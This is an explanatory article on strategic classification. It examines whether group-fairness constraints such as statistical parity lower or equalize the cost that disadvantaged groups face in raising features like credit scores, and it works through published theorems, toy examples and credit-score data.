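# Do group-fairness constraints lower the cost of strategic manipulation for disadvantaged groups?

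## What is a manipulation cost, and who pays more without a fairness constraint?

Strategic classification is the area of machine learning that deals with how people respond to the rule used to classify them. If a lender approves everyone above a certain credit score, applicants look for ways to raise their scores. If a university weighs test results, students who can afford it retake the test. These responses take money, time and know-how. A group that has less of these, or that starts further below the cutoff, faces a higher manipulation cost for the same loan or university place.

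In algorithmic fairness research, a standard remedy for unequal treatment of groups is to constrain the classifier (the rule that accepts or rejects people) so that some statistic, such as the acceptance rate, is equal for both groups. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, asked whether this also lowers the disadvantaged group's cost of getting accepted. It might, because a lender that must accept more people from a group will usually lower the score they need, and a lower score costs less to reach. But the statistic describes people before they react to the rule and doesn't measure manipulation costs.

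A fairness constraint may lower the disadvantaged group's own manipulation cost, narrow the gap between the groups' costs, or close that gap altogether. The gap can narrow without the disadvantaged group's cost falling, for example when a lender raises its approval threshold only for the advantaged group.

"Strategic manipulation" means changing one's features in response to a decision rule in order to get accepted. The term doesn't imply fraud, and in the usual model the change doesn't affect how qualified the person is. Keswani and Celis borrow an example from a news article. Two people with the same income, card debt and credit limit each receive a $1,200 stimulus check. One puts all of it toward the debt, while the other pays off $600 and saves $600. The first ends up with the higher credit score, though the two are arguably about equally likely to repay a new loan. Another line of research,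 which *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) distinguishes from this one, treats people's responses as real changes in behavior.

### The lender moves first

Suppose a lender sees one credit score per applicant, from 0 to 100, and accepts everyone at or above a threshold τ. The order of moves comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which sets up a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury publishes its classifier. The Contestant, who knows the classifier, may then alter his features at a cost, and the Jury classifies him on the altered features. This is a Stackelberg competition, the economists' term for a game in which one side commits first. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still defines strategic classification this way.

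In the model, a cost function c(x, x′) gives the cost of changing features from x to x′. In the simplest version, which is linear, each additional point of credit score costs α, so raising a score from 50 to 58 costs 8α, and keeping or lowering it costs nothing. Cost includes more than money. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) uses the term for everything that bears on the effort of changing a feature, and its main example is test preparation for the SAT, the American college admissions exam.

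An applicant then compares the cost of moving with the value of acceptance, which Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) set at 1 in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. Moving from x to x′ gives her a payoff of f(x′) − c(x, x′), where f(x′) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Her best response is the choice that maximizes this payoff. If the lender already accepts her, she does not move. Otherwise, she looks for the accepted position that costs the least to reach. In the lending case this is the threshold itself, since moving further costs more and brings no benefit. She moves there if the cost is at most 1, and otherwise does not move.

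Real applicants do not behave quite like this, because they rarely know the exact rule and learn it slowly. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the best response more as the institution's assumption about people than as a description of them. Their doubt influenced how they chose to measure cost.

### Burden, burden gap and spending

A classifier's burden on a person is the minimum cost she would have to incur to be accepted, whether or not she would choose to incur it. A group's burden is the average of its members' burdens, counting zero for anyone the lender already accepts. The burden gap is the disadvantaged group's burden minus the advantaged group's, so it is positive when the disadvantaged group faces higher costs on average. Spending is the average cost people actually incur, and it leaves out those who decide that acceptance isn't worth the cost.

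A toy example with four people in each group shows the arithmetic. The threshold is 58 and each point costs 0.05.

| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 80, 60, 50, 40 | 70, 50, 40, 30 |
| Minimum cost of acceptance | 0, 0, 0.4, 0.9 | 0, 0.4, 0.9, 1.4 |
| Burden | 0.325 | 0.675 |
| Spending | 0.325 | 0.325 |

The burden gap is 0.35, but the two groups spend the same amount because the person with a score of 30 doesn't manipulate, since it would cost 1.4 to get something worth 1.

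Milli and colleagues prefer burden to measures based on people's actual choices because burden stays meaningful when people respond badly or not at all. They worry that a gap in burden may keep an equally qualified person from the group with the higher burden from ever applying. If she does apply and succeeds, she still carries the cost afterwards, as a graduate carries student loans.

Milli and colleagues average burden over qualified people only, which in lending means those who would repay. They leave out future defaulters, reasoning that a loan can do a defaulter lasting harm, so making it easier to get does not clearly benefit them. They note that their results on burden also hold for averages over whole groups, provided the groups' starting scores are compared over whole groups too. Keswani and Celis let the analyst choose the subpopulation.

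Two papers that both report a "cost of manipulation" may be reporting different things. Keswani and Celis define a group's burden as the expected cost of its members' best responses. Taken literally, that formula measures spending, because a person deterred by the cost does nothing and so spends nothing. Their theorems, however, count the full distance to the threshold for every rejected person, so the theorems are about burden. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) uses a "cost of strategy" that, as the paper states, differs from the burden of Milli and colleagues.

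### Static fairness constraints

The fairness constraints here are requirements on the classifier's group statistics. Statistical parity, which some papers call demographic parity, requires the lender to accept the same share of each group. That share is the group's selection rate, and the "statistical rate" is the disadvantaged group's selection rate minus the advantaged group's. In the toy example, the lender accepts one of four people in the disadvantaged group and two of four in the advantaged group, so the statistical rate is −25 percentage points.

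Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected to parity on two counts. A lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, so long as the percentages match. And if the groups repay at different rates, parity rules out even a perfect predictor of repayment. Their alternatives look at qualified people separately. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the lender accepts, and "equal opportunity" requires it to be the same in both groups. Equalized odds adds a requirement on the unqualified: the false positive rate, the share of future defaulters whom the lender accepts, must match too. In symbols, with Ŷ = 1 for acceptance, Y = 1 for repayment and A for group membership, equalized odds is

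$$\Pr\{\hat Y=1\mid A=0,\,Y=y\}=\Pr\{\hat Y=1\mid A=1,\,Y=y\}\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1,$$

and equal opportunity keeps only the line for y = 1.

Keswani and Celis call such constraints static because the lender computes them on the features people have before they react. In the toy example, the acceptance rates in the lender's records are 50 and 25 percent. After everyone who finds it worthwhile climbs to 58, the rates are 100 and 75 percent. A constraint on the first pair of rates does not account for who had to climb, how far, or at what cost. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) lists the cost of meeting a decision rule as a fairness concern in addition to the fairness of the predictions.

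The lender can try to meet a fairness constraint with a group-blind rule, which applies one threshold to everyone, or a group-specific rule, which may set a different threshold for each group. When one group's scores are lower throughout the distribution, a single threshold equalizes selection rates only if it accepts everybody or nobody.

### Which lender to compare with

The effect of a fairness constraint on manipulation costs depends on what the lender would have done without it. Hardt and colleagues (2016) distinguish two possible baselines in their study of credit scores. One lender maximizes profit within each racial group separately, which leads to different thresholds for different groups. The other ignores race and applies the single most profitable threshold to everyone.

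The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) found that Black borrowers, on average, performed worse on their credit accounts than other borrowers with similar scores. A lender free to use race would therefore tend to set a higher score threshold for Black applicants. But US law and regulation keep race out of credit-scoring models, and most theory on manipulation costs starts from a race-blind lender, so the baseline here is one threshold for everyone.

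That baseline already fails the static tests. Hardt, Price and Srebro found that, among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely than white or Asian people to have the credit score of 620 that lenders commonly require for prime-rate loans. Milli and colleagues showed the corresponding result for manipulation costs in two versions.

### When one group starts lower

Suppose every applicant faces the same manipulation cost per point and the groups differ only in their starting scores. Milli and colleagues call group b "disadvantaged in features" relative to group a if, for every level l strictly between 0 and 1, the share of qualified members scoring at or below l is larger in b than in a. With F as the cumulative distribution of these scores, the condition is F_b(l) > F_a(l). Economists call this strict first-order stochastic dominance. This is a stronger condition than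 a lower average, since a group could have a lower average and still have a smaller share of its members at the very bottom.

In the model of Milli and colleagues, l is the probability of repayment given a person's features, not a credit score, and the classifier is a threshold on that probability. They assume that raising one's repayment probability is costly, that larger increases cost more, and that lowering it is free. A rejected applicant therefore aims for the lowest repayment probability that the classifier accepts, because it is the least costly to reach. Any classifier, however complicated, thus has the same effect on costs as a threshold at that level. In the credit data, the probability of repayment rises steadily with the credit score, so the score can stand in for it.

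Members of a disadvantaged group can have systematically lower scores than equally qualified people outside it. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer who counts grammatical errors in job applications. Errors predict poor work because careless applicants make more of them. But non-native speakers also make more errors, for reasons other than carelessness, so a meticulous non-native speaker ends up with the same score as a careless native speaker. Scores can also be lower because of proxies. If a group repays loans less often on average and the data contain a proxy for group membership, such as zip code, every member's score moves toward the group's average, including the scores of those who will repay.

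Under this disadvantage a single threshold always produces a positive burden gap, and the gap grows as the threshold rises. This is Theorem 4.5 of the paper (4.1 in another version). The proof is short and worth following, because it reduces the gap to a picture. The burden of group g is the cost of reaching the threshold, averaged over everyone below it:

$$B_g(\tau)=\int_0^{\tau} c(l,\tau)\,dF_g(l).$$

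Integration by parts moves the derivative from the distribution to the cost. The boundary terms vanish, since a person already at the threshold pays nothing and nobody sits below zero. What remains is

$$B_g(\tau)=\int_0^{\tau}\left(-\frac{\partial c(l,\tau)}{\partial l}\right)F_g(l)\,dl.$$

The bracket is the saving from starting a little higher, and it is positive. Subtracting one group's burden from the other's gives the gap:

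$$G(\tau)=\int_0^{\tau}\left(-\frac{\partial c(l,\tau)}{\partial l}\right)\bigl(F_b(l)-F_a(l)\bigr)\,dl.$$

Both factors are positive everywhere below the threshold, so the burden gap is positive. With linear costs, the saving is the constant α, so the gap is α times the area between the two groups' cumulative curves below the threshold. In the toy example, that area is 7 points and α is 0.05, so the gap is 0.35.

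Proving that the gap grows with the threshold requires one more condition. Raising the threshold extends the area to the right, which adds to the gap, but it could also shrink the saving inside the bracket. Milli and colleagues rule this out by assuming that ∂c/∂l does not increase as τ rises, which means that a one-point head start saves at least as much at a high threshold as at a low one. Linear costs satisfy the condition, as do costs that depend only on the distance climbed and rise ever more steeply with it. Costs that flatten out do not, because when the first few points add a lot to the cost and later ones add almost nothing, a head start saves less as the threshold rises. The gap would still be positive, since that part of the proof doesn't use the condition, but it would not be guaranteed to grow.

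The growth result is also specific to burden. Milli and colleagues report that the gap in utility (the value of acceptance minus the manipulation cost) never favors the disadvantaged group, but it need not widen as the threshold rises. An applicant who gives up loses at most the value of the loan, while her burden keeps rising with the threshold.

In the linear case, equalizing selection rates does not necessarily equalize manipulation costs. If a common threshold rises by one point, the burden gap grows by α times the difference between the groups' rejection rates, which is the difference between their selection rates with its sign reversed. In the toy example, where the rejection rates are 75 and 50 percent, raising the threshold from 58 to 60 increases the gap from 0.35 to 0.375. The selection rates at a threshold therefore give the slope of the burden gap at that point. The size of the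 gap also depends on how far below the threshold people's scores fall, which selection rates don't measure.

### When one group pays more per point

Now let the groups start from the same place and pay different prices. Group b is "disadvantaged in cost" if every change that costs a member of group a some amount costs a member of b that amount times k, for a fixed k greater than 1. The cheapest route to acceptance is then the same for both groups, and group b pays k times as much for it. Its burden is k times the other group's, and the gap follows at once:

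$$G(\tau)=(k-1)\,B_a(\tau).$$

This is Theorem 4.11 (4.2 in the other version). The advantaged group's burden cannot fall when the threshold rises, so the gap cannot fall either. If k is 1.5 and the advantaged group's burden is 0.325, the disadvantaged group's burden is about 0.49 and the gap is about 0.16.

The theorem requires the two groups to have the same distribution of features only among qualified people. Any single threshold then accepts the same share of qualified people from each group, so true positive rates are equal without any constraint. If the features of unqualified people also match, equalized odds holds too, and if the groups also repay at the same rate, so does statistical parity. When all these conditions hold, a lender's ordinary threshold already passes every static test. A static constraint therefore gives the lender no reason to change the threshold, and the disadvantaged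 group's manipulation cost remains k times as high as the other group's.

Milli and colleagues illustrate unequal manipulation costs with cases from outside lending. Wealthy people can buy followers to look influential on social media, while others have to attract them one at a time. High-achieving students from low-income families often do not apply to selective colleges that would cost them less, apparently because they lack information. When universities stopped the tenure clock for both parents after a birth, the gap in tenure rates between men and women widened, plausibly because the men had more of the extra year free for research. In lending, outstanding debt lowers a credit score. Borrowers can pay it down by earning more, but a persistent wage gap makes that harder for Black borrowers.

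The fixed multiple k is a simplification. Hu and colleagues assume only that any given improvement costs group b at least as much as it costs group a. In their model, the lender's equilibrium rule mistakenly approves some advantaged applicants and mistakenly rejects some disadvantaged ones.

In practice, the two disadvantages are likely to occur together. The Financial Health Network, which studies American household finances, combined a 2022 survey with credit records. After adjusting for people's age, it found that the oldest credit account was on average 13 years and 5 months old for Black consumers and 18 years and 5 months old for white consumers, which is a difference in features. Black consumers were also less likely to have had help from family or friends in lengthening their credit history, which is closer to a difference in cost. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that neither theorem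 covers the combination. With linear costs, the gap in burden is the area term from the first result plus (k − 1) times the burden that group b would have with group a's cost function. Both terms are positive and grow with the threshold.

### The credit-score study

Milli and colleagues tested their results on credit records that the Federal Reserve drew from the credit bureau TransUnion. The records cover 301,536 people and were drawn in June 2003 and updated in December 2004. Hardt, Price and Srebro later processed the scores, which most researchers call the FICO data, although they are TransUnion's TransRisk scores. The Federal Reserve reports that about 20 percent of the sample had no score, mostly because they had too few active accounts, so researchers who cite 301,536 scores are slightly wrong. Anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account over the following 18 to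 24 months counts as a defaulter. Milli and colleagues compare white and Black borrowers.

The original scores run from 300 to 850, and the usual prime-rate cutoff is 620. Milli and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 100, on which the cutoff is 58.

The first finding is that, among borrowers who repaid, the share of Black borrowers who start below any given score is at least as large as the share of white borrowers. *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models* (2021) finds the same ordering among non-defaulters in the same data. The ordering also holds for each group as a whole. The Federal Reserve published each group's TransRisk scores by tenths of the scored population, and adding up the percentages gives the following.

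| Share of group in the lowest... | Non-Hispanic white | Black |
|---|---|---|
| tenth of scores | 7.8% | 30.1% |
| two tenths | 16.4% | 52.6% |
| half | 45.1% | 85.4% |
| seven tenths | 64.7% | 93.2% |
| nine tenths | 88.0% | 98.3% |

More than half of the Black people in the sample had scores in the bottom fifth, so feature disadvantage is a fair description of these data.

Milli and colleagues assumed the costs rather than measuring them. They set a linear cost of α per point and computed the burden gap for every threshold from 0 to 100, at several values of α. The gap rose with the threshold each time, and rose faster when α was higher. They then assumed a higher cost per point for Black borrowers than for white borrowers, and the gap rose faster still as the ratio between the two costs increased. These results were inevitable, because the theorem guarantees a rising gap once the scores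 have the right ordering and the costs are linear, and α only scales it. The study's empirical content is the ordering of the scores. It includes no data on whether anyone tried to raise a score, or what doing so cost them.

The size of the gap also depends partly on the choice of scale, which is a convention. The Federal Reserve warns that there is no natural formula for putting scores from different models on a common scale, and a cost that is linear on one scale need not be linear on another. Stretching or squeezing the scale does not change the sign of the gap, however, because the applicants stay in the same order.

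The Federal Reserve's figures allow a rough estimate of the gap's size, assuming that moving up one percentile costs the same everywhere and that people are spread evenly within each tenth. A lender with its threshold at the median would impose an average climb of about 27 percentiles on Black people and 11 on white people, a gap of 16 or 17. With the threshold at the seventieth percentile, the averages are about 45 and 22, and the gap is 23. The difference grows, as the theorem requires, but the ratio falls from about 2.5 to about 2.1, so the claim that the gap grows with the threshold applies to differences and not to ratios. Under a pure cost disadvantage, the ratio would equal k at every threshold.

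None of this work imposes a fairness constraint. Milli and colleagues compared only thresholds that applied to both groups alike. Later papers sometimes misreport this. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) cites Milli and colleagues and Hu and colleagues for the claim that unequal manipulation costs can worsen disparities even under fairness constraints, but neither paper imposed one. Keswani and Celis describe the earlier results more accurately, as showing a large cost disparity for lenders that maximize only their own utility. They also note that the positive gap results from using a single threshold, and prove that under feature disadvantage some pair of group-specific thresholds always makes the gap negative. A lender could therefore reverse the disparity by choosing its thresholds for that purpose, but a fairness constraint makes it choose them for a different purpose.

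## Does selecting both groups at the same rate equalize their costs?

When one group's scores are lower throughout, a lender needs a separate threshold for each group to satisfy statistical parity in any useful way. Each group's manipulation burden then depends only on its own threshold, because an applicant only has to reach the threshold that applies to her.

Milli and colleagues proved that burden never falls when a threshold rises (Theorem 3.1). The theorem covers one population with one threshold, but the argument applies to each group separately. When the lender lowers a group's threshold, members who were below the old threshold need less effort to be accepted, and the rest still need none. So a fairness constraint lowers the disadvantaged group's burden exactly when it lowers that group's threshold, provided the old threshold rejected someone.

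In the toy example, the lender accepts two of the four advantaged applicants at a threshold of 58. The four disadvantaged applicants have scores of 70, 50, 40 and 30, so the lender can accept two of them as well by lowering their threshold to 50. The two it still rejects now need 10 and 20 more points, at 0.05 per point. The disadvantaged group's burden falls from 0.675 to 0.375, and the burden gap falls from 0.35 to 0.05.

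*Partial Fairness Awareness* assumes a general version of this in its model of group fairness, where the fair lender's threshold is below the group-blind threshold for the disadvantaged group and above it for the advantaged group. The disadvantaged group's burden then falls and the advantaged group's rises, which narrows the gap. The definition of statistical parity doesn't require this ordering, and even where it holds, the gap may not close completely.

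### What equal selection rates leave over

In *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025) split a group's cost of algorithmic recourse into two factors. Recourse means the changes a rejected person could make to reverse the decision. People whom the classifier accepts have nothing to change, so the average cost over the whole group is the group's rejection rate times the average cost among those rejected. The whole-group average is the group's burden if each person's recommended change is the lowest-cost one that works.

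With linear costs, the second factor splits again. Let α_g be what a member of group g pays per point, and let s_g be the group's average shortfall, which is the average distance below the threshold among the people the lender rejects:

$$s_g=\tau_g-\mathbb{E}[X\mid X<\tau_g,\ \text{group } g].$$

The average cost among the rejected is then α_g times s_g. With q_g as the rejection rate, the burden is

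$$B_g=\alpha_g\,q_g\,s_g.$$

In the toy example at the original threshold, the lender rejects three of the four disadvantaged applicants. These three fall short by 8, 18 and 28 points, an average of 18, so the burden is 0.05 × 0.75 × 18 = 0.675.

Now suppose the lender rejects both groups at the same rate q, as statistical parity requires. The rejection rate factors out, and the burden gap is

$$G=q\,(\alpha_b s_b-\alpha_a s_a).$$

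Keswani and Celis derive this expression as a special case of a more general theorem. The gap closes only if the average shortfalls, each multiplied by its group's cost per point, are equal, and statistical parity does not require this. The average shortfalls must match if both groups have the same cost per point, but if the disadvantaged group's cost per point is twice as high, its average shortfall must be half the other group's.

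Barrainkua and colleagues list three sources of a cost gap, which correspond to the three factors in the formula for burden. Groups may differ in their acceptance rates, their cost functions, and the features of their rejected members. Statistical parity removes the first source and has no effect on the second. It affects the third only indirectly, because moving a threshold changes which people fall below it and by how much. Barrainkua and colleagues conclude that statistical parity doesn't guarantee equal recourse costs. Cavus and Yardimci (2026) audited five datasets in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* and likewise found that gains in statistical parity did not reliably carry over to the cost of recourse.

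Barrainkua and colleagues also warn against the common practice of measuring recourse by averaging costs over rejected people only. Suppose two groups are the same size, and the classifier rejects 100 people in one and 1,000 in the other. If the average cost among the rejected is the same in both, the usual measure shows no disparity, although ten times as many people in the second group face that cost. This problem doesn't arise under statistical parity. Both groups then have the same rejection rate, so averaging over rejected people gives the same ratio between the groups' costs as averaging over everyone.

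Shortfalls can differ between groups with the same selection rate because the rate depends on how many people are below the threshold, not how far below it they are. In the toy example, the lender could set the disadvantaged group's threshold anywhere above 40 and up to 50 and still accept the same two people. That group's burden is 0.375 with a threshold of 50, which is more than the advantaged group's 0.325, but it falls to 0.25 with a threshold of 45. In a large population with continuous scores, the selection rate does fix the threshold, but rejected members of two groups with the same selection rate can still be at very different distances from their thresholds.

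Statistical parity removes the cost gap between two groups that differ only by a shift in their distributions. Suppose the disadvantaged group's distribution is the advantaged group's moved down by 10 points, with its shape unchanged. The thresholds that reject the same share of each group are then also 10 points apart. Every rejected person in one group has a counterpart in the other who is just as far from her own threshold, so the gap is zero if each point costs both groups the same. This holds for distributions of any shape and shifts of any size, however wide the gap would be under a single threshold.

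### Scores that follow a bell curve

Using the normal distribution, we can see how much of the gap remains when the groups differ in more than their average. The figures below are worked examples and do not come from any of the papers.

Let a group's scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let z = (τ − μ)/σ be the number of standard deviations by which the threshold exceeds the mean. The shortfall averaged over the whole group, counting zero for those accepted, is the area under the group's cumulative curve to the left of the threshold. For a normal distribution this area has a simple formula:

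$$B=\alpha\int_{-\infty}^{\tau}F(x)\,dx=\alpha\sigma\,\bigl[z\,\Phi(z)+\varphi(z)\bigr],$$

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution and φ its density.

Suppose the advantaged group has a mean score of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the disadvantaged group has a mean of 50. The lender starts with a threshold of 60 for everyone. It then adopts statistical parity by lowering the disadvantaged group's threshold to 50, so that it accepts half of each group. The advantaged group's threshold stays at 60, so its burden stays at 4.0 times its members' cost of gaining one point.

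| Disadvantaged group | Its burden at 60 | Burden gap at 60 | Its burden at 50 | Burden gap at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 10, same cost per point | 10.8 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation 15, same cost per point | 12.3 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation 10, double cost per point | 21.7 | 17.7 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Standard deviation 5, same cost per point | 10.0 | 6.1 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

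In every row, the disadvantaged group's threshold falls by 10 points, which cuts its burden by more than half. The gap between the two groups' burdens closes when the groups differ only in their mean score. About a quarter of the gap remains when the disadvantaged group's scores are more spread out or its members have a higher cost per point. When the disadvantaged group's scores are less spread out, the gap reverses, and the advantaged group bears twice the other group's burden.

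Equal selection rates put both thresholds at the same z, so the bracket in the formula is the same for both groups and the gap becomes

$$G=(\alpha_b\sigma_b-\alpha_a\sigma_a)\,\bigl[z\,\Phi(z)+\varphi(z)\bigr].$$

Under parity, the gap no longer depends on the groups' mean scores. Its sign depends on which group has the larger product of cost per point and score spread. If one group has half the other's spread and double its cost per point, there is no gap.

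Parity also leaves a wider gap when the lender is more selective, because the bracket grows as the acceptance rate falls. The bracket is about 0.05 when the lender accepts 90 percent of each group, 0.40 when it accepts half, and 1.33 when it accepts 10 percent. For a disadvantaged group with a standard deviation of 15, the gap at those rates is 0.2, 2.0 and 6.6, while the ratio between the two burdens stays at 1.5. A highly selective university that satisfies statistical parity could therefore leave a much larger gap between the groups' burdens than a lender that accepts nearly everyone, even if the two institutions' applicants have the same distribution of scores.

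Two of these rows don't meet the strict definition of feature disadvantage. With a standard deviation of 15, the disadvantaged group has the larger share above 90. With a standard deviation of 5, the advantaged group has the larger share below 30. The curves cross in both cases, so the theorem about single thresholds doesn't apply, although a common threshold of 60 still gives the disadvantaged group the higher burden.

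The first row can also show why a closed gap says little about the disadvantaged group's own cost. The lender could have met statistical parity with other pairs of thresholds:

| Threshold, advantaged / disadvantaged | Share of each group accepted | Burden of each group |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 50 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 65 / 55 | 31% | 7.0 |
| 70 / 60 | 16% | 10.8 |

All three pairs equalize the selection rates and bring the gap to zero. With the last pair, the disadvantaged group still faces a threshold of 60 and a burden of 10.8, as it did before the constraint, and the constraint only raises the advantaged group's burden to the same level. Barrainkua and colleagues object to gap measures for this reason and recommend also reporting the burden of the worst-off group. Statistical parity allows any of the three pairs, so the lender's choice between them depends on its objective.

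Measuring what applicants actually spend would give yet another result. In the row with double costs, suppose a point costs 0.05 for the advantaged group and 0.10 for the disadvantaged group, and acceptance is worth 1. Advantaged applicants will then raise their scores by up to 20 points and disadvantaged applicants by up to 10. At thresholds of 60 and 50, the burdens are 0.20 and 0.40. But average spending is about 0.17 in the advantaged group and 0.16 in the disadvantaged group, because more disadvantaged applicants give up. After everyone has reacted, the lender accepts about 98 percent of the advantaged group and 84 percent of the disadvantaged group. Judged by spending alone, parity would seem to have removed the disparity in this example.

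### When some points cost more than others

Linear costs are convenient, but the cost of raising a credit score by one point probably depends on the score. Keswani and Celis's Theorem 3.3 allows for this. Recall that the burden is an integral of two factors: the group's cumulative distribution and the saving from starting one point higher. Suppose this saving is always at least m and at most M. Replacing it with m everywhere gives a lower bound on a group's burden, and replacing it with M gives an upper bound. What remains in the integral is the area under the cumulative curve, which equals the rejection rate times the average shortfall. Subtracting one group's bounds from the other's gives

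$$m\,q_b s_b-M\,q_a s_a\ \le\ G\ \le\ M\,q_b s_b-m\,q_a s_a.$$

Keswani and Celis write the theorem in a longer form, in order to bring in the statistical rate H. Their upper bound, in the notation used here, is

$$G\le -m\,\tau_a H+(M\tau_b-m\tau_a)\,q_b+m\,E_a-M\,E_b,$$

where E_g is group g's rejection rate times the average score of its rejected members. The two forms are equivalent. The longer one shows that setting H to zero removes only one of several terms. It can also mislead, since it looks as though each increase in the statistical rate reduces the bound by a fixed amount. The lender can change H only by moving a threshold, and when it does so, other terms in the bound change too.

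The theorem holds regardless of which group is disadvantaged or whether one group's scores are lower throughout. It also holds for any part of the population, such as people who would repay, as long as the rejection rates and shortfalls are calculated for the same people.

When every point costs the same, m equals M, the bounds meet, and the theorem reduces to the linear identity. The bounds quickly become less informative as m and M move apart. Under statistical parity, they guarantee a positive gap only if the disadvantaged group's average shortfall is more than M/m times the other group's. For the group with a standard deviation of 15, the shortfalls differ by a factor of 1.5, so the theorem guarantees a positive gap only if no point costs more than 1.5 times as much as any other. If the two groups have equal spreads, their shortfalls are the same, and the bounds include zero whatever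 the costs are.

A cost function that Keswani and Celis use in some of their experiments shows how much this matters. Moving from x to x′ costs x′² − x², so points near the top of the scale cost more than points near the bottom. In the first row of the table, where the two groups have equal spreads and thresholds of 60 and 50, the gap was zero under linear costs. Under this function, the advantaged group's burden is about 429 and the disadvantaged group's about 349, so the gap is −80. The disadvantaged group's rejected members have just as many points to gain, but they gain them lower on the scale, where each point costs less. The theorem's bounds for this case, −479 and 479, are correct but too wide to be of much use.

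Parity can just as easily leave the disadvantaged group with the higher burden, even when the distributions have the same shape. This happens if points cost more near the bottom of the scale, perhaps because lenders won't open the accounts that a person with a poor record needs to improve it. With a single threshold, stretching or squeezing the score scale could change the size of the gap but not its sign, because everyone had to reach the same score. With two thresholds, the groups have to gain points in different parts of the scale, so the sign depends on where points cost more. A claim that statistical parity closes the gap in some population therefore depends on costs along the whole scale, which nobody in this literature has measured.

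Theorem 3.4 extends the bounds to groups with different cost functions. Each group gets its own smallest and largest saving per point:

$$m_b\,q_b s_b-M_a\,q_a s_a\ \le\ G\ \le\ M_b\,q_b s_b-m_a\,q_a s_a.$$

Keswani and Celis give the example of a disadvantaged group whose costs are a constant multiple k of the advantaged group's, with linear costs and equal selection rates. If the advantaged group's cost is 1 per point, the gap is q(k·s_b − s_a). This exceeds the gap under equal costs by (k − 1)·q·s_b, the extra cost that the disadvantaged group's rejected members would bear, averaged over the whole group. Equalizing selection rates doesn't remove this extra cost unless the lender accepts everyone, but the lender can reduce it by rejecting fewer people or people closer to the threshold.

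### Several features at once

Most classifiers use more than one feature, and a rejected applicant can choose which of them to change. Theorem 4.1 covers a lender that computes a weighted sum of the features, with fixed weights, and compares it with a threshold for the applicant's group. Every feature counts in the applicant's favor, applicants can only raise features, and costs are linear in each feature.

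The proof reduces this to the case of a single score, by way of an earlier result of Hu and colleagues about how a rational applicant behaves. For each feature, divide its weight in the lender's formula by what it costs to raise. This gives the number of points that one unit of cost buys. An applicant who wants to spend as little as possible puts all her effort into the feature with the highest ratio, or splits it among features that tie for the highest. If that ratio is w*_g for members of group g, each point of the total score costs them 1/w*_g, and the burden gap is

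$$G=\frac{q_b s_b}{w^*_b}-\frac{q_a s_a}{w^*_a}.$$

This is the linear identity again, with 1/w*_g as the cost per point and shortfalls measured in the lender's total score. Keswani and Celis write it as a term in H plus a remainder. The printed theorem multiplies both groups' average scores by the disadvantaged group's rejection rate, but the proof correctly uses each group's own rate. The two versions agree under statistical parity.

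For example, suppose a lender's formula gives 2 points for each additional account in good standing and 6 points for each $1,000 of debt paid off. An advantaged applicant's costs are 1 unit per account and 2 units per $1,000 of debt. Each point costs her half a unit if she opens accounts and a third of a unit if she pays off debt, so she pays off debt. A disadvantaged applicant, whose wages are lower, has the same cost per account but a cost of 6 units per $1,000 of debt. Each point costs her half a unit through accounts and a full unit through debt repayment, so she opens accounts. Although debt repayment costs her three times as much as it costs the advantaged applicant, each point costs her only 1.5 times as much because she can open accounts instead. If both groups preferred to open accounts, the difference in the cost of repaying debt would not affect the burden gap.

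When a classifier uses several features, the rule that a group's burden falls exactly when its threshold falls assumes that the weights stay the same. A lender that trains a new classifier under a fairness constraint may also change the weights, which changes everyone's score and possibly the least costly way to raise it. In the example, suppose the lender cuts the weight on debt repayment from 6 to 4. Repaying debt now raises an advantaged applicant's score by 2 points per unit of cost, so each point costs half a unit in both groups. Comparing thresholds alone would not show that the cost per point became equal because it rose for the advantaged group, while the disadvantaged group's stayed the same.

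Keswani and Celis also consider a cost for changing several features that rises with the square of the distance moved. A person's minimum cost of reaching the threshold is then proportional to the square of their shortfall, so people far below the threshold weigh much more heavily in the average. If scores are normally distributed and half of each group is accepted, the burden is proportional to the variance of the scores. A disadvantaged group with a standard deviation of 15 would have 2.25 times the burden of an advantaged group with a standard deviation of 10, compared with 1.5 times under linear costs.

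The theorem for this case gives only a weak upper bound on the gap. Under quadratic costs, a head start saves almost nothing for a person just below the threshold, so the smallest saving m is zero. The term for the advantaged group's burden then disappears from the bound, leaving M·q_b·s_b, which is positive whenever the lender rejects anyone from the disadvantaged group. Unlike the equation for linear costs, the bound therefore cannot show that the gap has closed.

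### Does closing the gap require at least equal selection?

The identity shows that equal selection rates are not sufficient for equal costs. Keswani and Celis remark informally that a statistical rate of at least zero is "necessary (but not sufficient)" for a low burden gap, meaning that a lender that selects the disadvantaged group at a lower rate shouldn't expect the groups' costs to be close.

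Keswani and Celis write that a negative statistical rate implies that the disadvantaged group's threshold is similar to or higher than the other group's. Since the disadvantaged group also has lower scores, they conclude that its rejected members are likely to be further from their threshold. They don't state this as a theorem, and it is false in general.

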